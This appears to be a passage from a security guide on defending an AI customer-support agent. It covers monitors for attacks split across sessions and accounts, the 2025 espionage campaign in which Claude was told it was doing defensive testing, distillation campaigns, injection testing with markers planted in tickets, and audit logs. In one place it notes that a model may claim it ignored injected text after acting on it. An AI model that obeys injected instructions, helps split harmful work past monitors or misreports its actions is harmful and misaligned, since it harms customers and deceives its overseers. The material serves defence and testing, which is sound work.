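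A monitor that reads the whole conversation catches most harmful tasks that are split across messages and can't be recognized from any single one. But the monitor that judged combined intent did not work against injections, because it flagged at least 63% of the harmless conversations at every setting. Those conversations looked malicious because they contained an injection, even though the agent had ignored it. Judging the agent's actions works for both kinds of attack.

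A flag was well timed if it came between the agent's first harmful step and the step that completed the goal. Most mistimed flags came too early, often during preparation. An early flag can still stop a real attacker, but a reviewer who opens the conversation may find only requests that an honest user might have made. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, and so did no harm, most of the action-based monitors still flagged 28% to 48% of the conversations.

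One model wrote all the test conversations, and none of the attackers adapted to the monitor, so real results could be worse. If each of the retailer's 10,000 monthly tickets produced one conversation, a 10% false-alarm rate could give its staff 1,000 false alarms a month. Monitoring also requires at least one extra model call for every message the agent writes, and two for the design in the last row.

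### Remembering earlier sessions

A monitor that reads one conversation misses the student who opens a new chat for each paragraph. Isak and Dressman's system, Magnet, keeps a record for each user:

1. Experts list the components of each forbidden project.
2. Software notes which components each session produced, as a string of ones and zeros.
3. It combines the user's sessions with a logical "or", so a component stays in the record once any session has produced it.
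4. It flags the user when the record contains a set share of any project's components.

Suppose the tutoring service lists five components (an outline, an opening, two arguments and a conclusion) and sets the threshold at 80%. The software flags the student once the model has produced four of them. Hundreds of innocent chats in between don't change this, though they could hide the pattern from a system that averages or summarizes a user's history. The record also depends on what the model produced, not on the user's stated reasons, which are easy to invent.

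Such a record never shrinks, so a student who gets help with one part of each of five essays over a year ends up with the same record as one who obtained a complete essay. The system also misses projects that the experts did not list, and Isak and Dressman leave for future work the problem of attackers who use several accounts.

### Comparing accounts

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, address the problem of multiple accounts by grouping similar requests, whoever sent them:

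1. An ordinary monitor scores each request for suspicion.
2. An embedding model converts the request and its context into a vector.
3. The software adds it to the group with the most similar vectors, or starts a new group if none is close enough.
4. If the request is very suspicious, or the group has collected enough moderately suspicious ones, a language model reads the worst examples together and decides whether to allow the request.

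The software compares each request only with the center of each group, because comparing it with every earlier request would be too slow. Few requests reach the last step, and about 99% of traffic has almost no added delay.

The researchers hid split hacking exercises in ordinary traffic and counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
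| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Grouping | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Grouping | 65.8% | 1.47% |

At a more sensitive setting with the larger background, grouping caught 85.0% of attacks and refused 4.30% of harmless conversations. The ordinary monitor refused 9.01% of harmless conversations when set to catch as many attacks. Grouping is better, but it misses many attacks, and its performance fell as the harmless traffic grew.

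Six people then spent two months attacking the system with full knowledge of how it worked. They could delay detection by making related requests look less alike, so the researchers changed the system to compare each request with several nearby groups. The exercise also showed that grouping helped catch ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers tend to reuse variations of the same prompt across accounts.

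*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) compares eight defenses for services that can't link accounts, ranging from scoring each request alone to keeping a running record of the operations they have released.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even the larger background in that test contained one harmful conversation for every 100 harmless ones. Real misuse is probably much rarer, and this changes what a flag means. Let *p* be the share of accounts that belong to misusers, *r* the share of misusers a detector catches, and *f* the share of innocent accounts it flags. The share of flags that are right is

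*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose a provider has a million accounts, 100 of which belong to misusers, and its detector catches 90% of them:

| False-alarm rate | Misusers flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | about 47% |

At ten minutes per flag, reviewers would spend about 1,700 hours on the first detector's flags and about 32 hours on the second's. If the provider automatically suspended every flagged account, the first detector would cut off 111 innocent customers for each misuser.

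The 1.47% false-alarm rate from Brown and colleagues' test would be even worse. It is also a rate per conversation, so a customer who has hundreds of conversations has hundreds of chances to trigger a false alarm.

Requiring a second detector to flag an account too can reduce false alarms. If two detectors each flag 1% of innocent accounts and their mistakes are independent, only 0.01% of innocent accounts trigger both. But the mistakes are unlikely to be independent. Dana, the retailer's security engineer, writes exploits to test her patches, so almost any detector that examines her requests will flag her as an attacker. A useful second check uses different information, such as whether her employer has approval for this work.

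### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude against about 30 organizations, according to AFP's *Anthropic says Chinese state hackers deployed AI for autonomous attacks* (2025). Anthropic attributed the attack to a Chinese state-sponsored group and published its account that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Qasim (2025) reports in *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* that the hackers breached a small number of the targets.

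The hackers told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a cybersecurity firm, and Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the operation independently, according to *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. Brown and colleagues explain that the hackers also split the work, using software outside Claude to hold the overall plan and give Claude small jobs that a legitimate tester might also request. Anthropic later identified the campaign by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

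A check on each request could have stopped this misuse only by refusing jobs that security teams do every day. Verifying the claim to be a security firm might have helped more, and providers have since introduced vetting programs partly for this purpose. Nearly all the public details come from Anthropic, including the estimate of how much Claude did unaided.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that every class of attacker the company investigated, from state agencies to lone individuals, now uses a similar method.

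### Distillation through thousands of accounts

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It resembles a split task because a single programming question is harmless, but millions of answers can help a competitor copy the model's abilities. Distillation is also a normal way for companies to make smaller versions of their own models. Anthropic objects to large, covert campaigns that distill its models without permission.

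Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, none of the three had responded when it published its article. Anthropic's September figures are larger:

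| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly three million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or about 860 per account. The retailer's support assistant would make about 1,000 a day if it handled 10,000 tickets a month with three model requests each. A volume limit strict enough to catch the campaign's average account would also catch the retailer.

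Moonshot's accounts sometimes sent fewer requests each. Anthropic found that Moonshot had passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and shown them Claude's answers, while the customers believed they were using Moonshot's Kimi model. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six per account per day.

Banning accounts one at a time doesn't work well against such networks. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organization and act against them together. This requires care because some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

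On September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. Stan (2026) notes in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* that the advisory also disputes DeepSeek's well-known $5.6 million training cost, which the agencies say omits the cost of data obtained this way.

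China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the allegations were groundless and had no legal basis. A spokesperson called distillation a common practice and a neutral technique that developers use around the world, including in the United States (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The foreign ministry called the advisory "unfounded accusations and smears" (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*).

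The ministry is right that the technique is standard, as the US agencies and Anthropic both acknowledge. But that doesn't address the separate charge that companies used false identities and stolen payment cards to get access. However, Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders can't check how it attributed the accounts to them. The advisory also places DeepSeek's use of Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released that model in September 2025.

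### Signals and responses at each level

The retailer and its provider can both monitor at four levels, though they have different information:

| Level | Signal for the retailer | Signal for the provider | Possible response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Request | A refund above the limit | A request for forbidden content | Refuse, or ask for approval |
| Session | Several refunds to one customer | Steps that add up to a forbidden result | Pause the task and ask for a reason |
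| Account | A worker whose refunds are often just below the limit | A new account that immediately runs at maximum usage | Review the account, slow it down or verify the user's identity |
| Linked accounts | Refunds from several workers' logins on one laptop | Similar requests from accounts on one proxy network | Investigate, then suspend the group |

The higher levels catch more kinds of split task but depend on weaker evidence. All the retailer's staff share an office network, so a rule that links accounts by network address would treat them as one suspect. Several independent links, such as the same laptop and the same customer's payment card, are stronger evidence.

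The provider's response to a flag should depend on how likely the flag is to be right. If fewer than 1% of flags are right, the provider can justify a simple extra check but not a suspension. Anthropic can require an account that shows signs of abuse to verify the user's identity, and bans it if the user fails. An honest customer can usually pass this check, though some will resent it. A person should review the evidence before the provider suspends an account, and the customer should be able to appeal. In an emergency, the provider can block the dangerous activity first and decide about the account later.

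The US agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers to make them less useful for training. This is worrying when the suspicion is wrong. A customer whose account stops working can complain, but one who receives slightly worse answers may never find out, and may pass them on to their own customers.

### Privacy and the limits of what a provider can see

To compare requests over time, a provider must keep some record of them, which conflicts with the privacy that many customers want. Under a zero-retention contract, the provider doesn't keep the text after answering. A hospital or law firm has good reasons to want this, and so does the retailer, whose tickets contain names and addresses. The provider can still check each request as it arrives, but it can't check later whether a hundred of them together amount to forbidden use.

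In May 2026, Anthropic investigated a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers access to Claude from regions where the company doesn't offer it. The investigation began after Anthropic's filter blocked a request about making a virus more transmissible. The platform sent its traffic through a zero-retention service, which hid the content. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator regained access within days. Anthropic concludes that safe access to advanced biological capabilities requires keeping some data, along with evidence about users and their institutions.

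A provider could keep less than the full text. A record like Magnet's needs only a list of components, and the provider could delete it after a few months. But even a list of the dangerous subjects someone has asked about is sensitive. Deleting the text also removes evidence that could clear an innocent user, which matters when most flags are wrong. A reasonable compromise is to keep the text briefly, let reviewers open it only after a flag, and record who opened it.

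Shared keys cause a different problem because they hide the people behind an account. Anthropic found one account that a reseller used to relay requests for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. A record for that account would mix all their work. It could contain every component of a forbidden project even if no customer wanted more than one, and a real misuser could go unnoticed among the other customers.

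The provider likewise can't tell Priya and her colleagues apart when they use the support assistant's service account, unless the retailer sends an identifier for each person. The retailer can monitor its own staff more easily, because it knows who is behind each session and can compare the model's requests with the refunds that followed. The retailer should tell its staff about the monitoring and limit it to work accounts.

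Misuse can also extend across companies. Anthropic describes proxy networks that spread their traffic over its own API and other companies' cloud platforms. In another case, the operator of more than 20 dating apps used Claude to play over 4,700 invented people in conversations with at least 25,000 real people in two weeks. A second provider's model suggested replies for paid workers, and a third provider's model edited the profile pictures. The instructions given to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-playing app, and no single conversation revealed the fraud.

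The US agencies want model providers, cloud platforms and resellers to compare their data. Sharing whole conversations would expose what innocent customers wrote to companies they have never dealt with. Sharing only the details of banned accounts, such as network addresses and payment methods, reveals much less, but one provider's mistake could lock a customer out of several services. Providers should therefore treat a shared warning as a reason to investigate, not as proof.

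Sharing also can't cover models that people run themselves. In the setup Jones and colleagues tested, an attacker could run the weak model on a private computer and send only the harmless-looking tasks to a provider, so the finished result would exist only on the attacker's machine.

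## Testing, logging and reviewing the permissions

The retailer now sets permissions on the provider's platform, in the order system, in the document index and in the software that checks tool calls. A mistake in any of these can go unnoticed for months, because people seldom report having permissions they shouldn't have.

Official guidance on finding such mistakes is uneven. In May, CISA (2026) and five partner agencies published guidance on AI agents that warns of privilege escalation and accountability gaps. NIST is adapting its catalog of security controls to AI, but its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* still listed the versions for agents as proposals in October. OWASP has the most specific instructions for testing roles, which cover ordinary web applications but also apply well to AI.

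### Testing every role against every operation

OWASP's *Authorization Testing Automation Cheat Sheet* recommends writing the role table as a file that both people and software can read. A test program then signs in as each role, tries every operation and compares the results with the file. Part of the retailer's file might look like this:

| Operation | Support staff | Supervisor | Finance manager | Developer | Auditor | Not signed in |
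| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refund $50.00 on own ticket | Allow | Deny | Deny | Deny | Deny | Deny |
| Refund $50.01 without approval | Deny | Deny | Deny | Deny | Deny | Deny |
| Approve a colleague's $500.00 refund | Deny | Allow | Deny | Deny | Deny | Deny |
| Approve a colleague's $500.01 refund | Deny | Deny | Allow | Deny | Deny | Deny |
| Draft a system prompt | Deny | Deny | Deny | Allow | Deny | Deny |
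| Read the logs | Deny | Deny | Deny | Deny | Allow | Deny |

The amounts are on either side of each limit because small programming errors show up there. The last column follows OWASP's *Testing for Bypassing Authorization Schema (OTG-AUTHZ-002)*, which has testers try each function without logging in.

An owner's account is useless for testing the "deny" cases, since an owner can do nearly everything. AppSec Labs' *Authorization Testing* asks clients for an account in every role, plus at least two accounts at the same level with access to different data. The retailer would use two support accounts and have each try to open the other's tickets, a check that isn't possible with one account per role. If AppSec Labs can't get an account for a role, it reports that role as untested.

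OpenAI recommends checking permissions on its platform in both the dashboard and the API. This would show whether Marco, the contractor, can upload files with an unrestricted key. The tester should wait 30 minutes after any change, or the results may reflect the old permissions.

The program should also call the order system directly. If it requests a $400 refund only through the assistant, the model may decline, and nobody will discover that the order system has no limit. OWASP's sample program counts any unexpected response as an error, even if the operation didn't go through. This is sensible because a crashed server also blocks every operation, which a test could mistake for a working permission check.

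Suppose the full grid has 180 cells, 30 allowed and 150 forbidden, and the program finds three errors of each kind. The retailer could report that 97% of the cells are correct, but the separate rates are more useful:

- false permits: 3 of 150 forbidden cases, or 2%;
- false refusals: 3 of 30 allowed cases, or 10%.

The retailer should fix every false permit before release. False refusals matter too, since they tempt administrators to grant broader roles.

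One run per cell is enough when ordinary code makes the decision, but not when a model does. *RFC AI Agent Security*, a response to a request for information on the subject, gives the example of an airline's agent that approves a refund on three of five identical attempts. If a model wrongly grants a request 10% of the time, a single run will miss the problem 90% of the time, and 20 runs will miss it about 12% of the time.

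OWASP recommends repeating the tests for every new release, because most authorization problems appear when developers add or change features without working out the effect on permissions.

### Testing with injected text

The grid tests what people can do with their own permissions. To test what outsiders like Colin can do with someone else's, the retailer needs a copy of the system with invented customers, a dummy payment service and a mailbox that delivers nothing. The test has five steps:

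1. List every source of text that an outsider can influence, such as tickets, attachments, the courier's error messages and tool descriptions.
2. Put a different marker in each source. A marker is a request for a harmless action, such as an email to a test address, with a code that identifies the source. Put unique invented addresses in restricted records too, so that any leak is easy to recognize.
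3. Confirm that the agent can perform the action when an authorized user asks for it.
4. Run the same tickets with and without markers, and with the defenses on and off.
5. Check the payment records, the mailbox and the database for effects.

The third step prevents testers from crediting a defense for attacks that failed because the agent couldn't carry them out. In the office tasks where no attack worked even without a defense, Narisetty and colleagues found that their small agent could achieve only three of the six attack goals when asked directly.

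The last step matters because a model can claim to have ignored a note after acting on it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) distinguishes an attempted action from its completed impact, which gives several possible results:

| What the agent did | Effect | Interpretation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignored the marker | None | The model resisted, so the test didn't reach the outside check |
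| Made the forbidden call | None | The outside check worked |
| Made the forbidden call | Email sent or money paid | The attack succeeded |
| Repeated a false claim to the user | None yet | A person may act on it |

If the model resists most markers, the tester can send the forbidden calls directly to the checker, which may otherwise go untested until the model fails.

Testers should know how the defenses work and have time to revise their attacks, because this can make the attacks far more successful. CAISI, a center within NIST, worked with the UK AI Security Institute to attack an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the best new one 81%. The testers developed their attacks on one set of office tasks and measured them on another, so they weren't just exploiting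 quirks of particular tasks. The attacks also worked in the banking, travel and Slack environments.

The retailer should report results separately for each harmful action, because a low success rate for leaking the customer database is more alarming than a high one for sending a silly reply. CAISI's average success rate across five attack goals was 57%, but attacks succeeded far more often for some goals than for others, and the goals ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom.

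An assistant that refuses everything will stop every attack, so the test also has to measure ordinary work. Narisetty and colleagues propose recording attack success, the share of legitimate tasks completed, the number of approval requests and the extra computation. Some ordinary tickets should contain instructions that the assistant ought to follow, such as a customer's request to correct a delivery address.

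### What zero successful attacks prove

A test with no successful attacks doesn't establish that the success rate is zero. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of working and the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For more than about 30 attempts, this is close to 3/*n*.

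| Attempts, all failed | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

PACE's result of 0 in 30 is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 9.5%. A system with that rate would pass a 30-attempt test one time in twenty. If the retailer gets ten malicious tickets a month, a 9.5% rate means about one successful attack a month, while a 1% rate means about one a year. One success in 300 attempts would raise the upper limit from 1.0% to about 1.6%.

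The weak point is the assumption that the attempts are independent. Suppose the 300 attempts consist of ten techniques, each reworded 30 times, and all versions of a technique succeed or fail together. The test then has only ten independent attempts, and the upper limit is 25.9%. The limit also applies only to the mixture of attacks in the test, so it doesn't cover an attacker who invents an eleventh technique, however many times the first ten are reworded.

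A reviewer can check the order system's $50 limit by reading the few lines of code that enforce it, so the limit doesn't need this kind of statistics. Easier review is a practical advantage of putting as many rules as possible in ordinary code.

### What the log needs to contain

Tests can't anticipate every failure, so the retailer also needs records that let an auditor reconstruct one. OpenAI recommends evidence that links the person who started the work to the agent, the task, the action and its effect. Suppose Colin's toaster comes back to the warehouse in perfect working order, three days after the retailer refunded it. The auditor looks up the payment and finds this record:

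| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Request and step | Request 20417, step 4 |
| Time | December 1, 2026, 14:06:31 UTC |
| Original requester | Priya, from her signed-in session |
| Acting identity | Assistant's service account, then billing agent |
| Role and limit | Support staff, $50 |
| Model and prompt | Exact model version; system prompt 41; tool policy 12 |
| Sources read | Ticket 8812 (customer, untrusted); order 5530 (order system, trusted) |
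| Tool and arguments | Pay refund: order 5530, $45.00 |
| Policy decision | Ask Priya, because she had not marked the ticket for a refund |
| Approval | Priya, for these exact values, four seconds after the request appeared |
| Effect | Payment of $45.00 completed |

The payment went through Priya's session and the tool policy, so a stolen API key doesn't explain it. The policy correctly required confirmation, but Priya confirmed within four seconds, too fast to have read the ticket. The auditor opens the assistant's summary, which cites a technician's report. The only sources were the order record and the ticket, so the auditor checks the ticket and finds Colin's note.

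The version numbers let the auditor find the rest of the explanation by comparing prompt 41, which went live the day before, with prompt 40. A developer had removed a line telling the assistant to attribute claims to the customer. The auditor can now search for other refunds that staff confirmed under prompt 41. Without a record of the sources and versions, the retailer might have blamed Priya and left the prompt as it was.

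Nobody exceeded their permissions in this incident, but the record doesn't show whether Priya used her judgment before she clicked to approve. NIST warns that reflexive approvals undermine the accountability they are supposed to provide.

The log needs to include refused calls too, because a series of denials may be the first sign of an attack. It should also be hard to alter, so the assistant's service account should be able to add records but not change or delete them. Booth and colleagues list tamper-proof agent logs among the topics on which NIST is still seeking advice.

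Logging can also lose events under load. Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification* has the software discard the oldest waiting events when its queue is full, and recommends counting the discarded events. That may be acceptable for routine lookups, but the retailer would do better to refuse a refund it can't log.

A complete log is also attractive to attackers. NIST notes that people often leave API keys readable in logs, so the software should remove them before writing each entry. The log can refer to a ticket by number and store a hash of its text, so the auditor can check whether anyone has edited the ticket since the model read it. *AgentOps Failure Observability* (2026), a draft format for recording agents' actions, doesn't require logs to include users' text or the model's hidden reasoning.

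Companies that use agents from several vendors will want a common format. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced in September that it had taken over the Agent Control Standard. 01net's *Agent Control Standard Launches Open Framework for Runtime Governance of AI Agents* explains that the standard adds checkpoints when an agent takes steps such as receiving input, calling a tool or saving a memory. At each checkpoint, a policy allows, denies or modifies the action. The standard's records extend log formats that security teams already use.

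### When to review permissions

Some reviews should follow a calendar and others should follow an event:

| Trigger | What to do |
| --- | --- |
| Every three months | Compare permissions granted with permissions used, and remove unused roles and keys |
| Someone leaves or changes jobs | Remove their old roles, keys and sessions, and find a new owner for their service accounts |
| A new tool, or a new version of one | Add it to the grid, and test its output and description as sources of injection |
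| A new prompt or policy | Rerun the grid and the ordinary tickets |
| A new model | Rerun everything, with new attacks |
| An incident | Add the case to the tests |

Lack of use suggests that a permission is unnecessary but doesn't prove it. A finance manager may approve a refund above $500 only twice a year, so the reviewer should ask before removing the role.

Departures are easier to handle automatically. Booth and colleagues suggest that SCIM, a standard for creating and removing accounts across systems, could also create and remove agents' identities. A person must still decide what should happen to an agent whose owner has left, so every service account needs a named owner.

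New tools deserve a review even when each one looks harmless, because together they may allow a new chain of requests, such as reading orders and then posting them to a public web page.

A model upgrade can change the assistant's behavior even if every permission stays the same. The new model may try things the old one never did, such as splitting a refund. Old tests can also make the new model look more secure than it is. In CAISI's experiment, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, until the testers wrote attacks specifically for it. The retailer should use a fixed model version where the provider offers one, and switch only after running the tests.

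### When someone steals a key or hijacks an agent

The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025) bases its incident guide on NIST's standard sequence, which runs from preparation through detection, containment and recovery to a review afterward. For the support assistant, the steps could be:

1. Record the time and put one person in charge.
2. Turn off the tools that pay refunds and send email.
3. Save the logs and a list of what the compromised credential can do.
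4. Disable the credential, and block the server or account from getting a new one.
5. End running tasks and sessions, and cancel tokens that other services already hold.
6. Try the old key and an old token. When both fail, record the time of containment.
7. Use the log to find every record read, payment made, email sent and setting changed.
8. Reverse what is reversible, and notify the provider, affected customers and any authority that the law requires.
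9. Fix the cause, issue narrower credentials and rerun the tests before turning the tools back on.

The *AI Agent Incident Response Runbook* from Reco, a security vendor, also puts saving the evidence before revoking access, with a target of 15 minutes for both. If a thief is downloading customers' files, the retailer should revoke access first. Disabling a key rather than deleting the account behind it should leave the logs intact.

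For the fifth step, which is easy to forget, OpenAI advises companies to check that they have contained access already issued and work already delegated, because the billing agent may still hold a valid token after the assistant has lost its own.

After an agent is hijacked, its operator has to remove the input that hijacked it as well as replace its key. If Colin's ticket is still in the queue, the assistant will read it again with its new credentials, so the retailer has to quarantine the ticket and delete any notes or summaries that the assistant wrote after reading it.

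Reco considers containment the step most worth rehearsing. The retailer can practice this on its test copy and measure the time from the first alert until the old key stops working.
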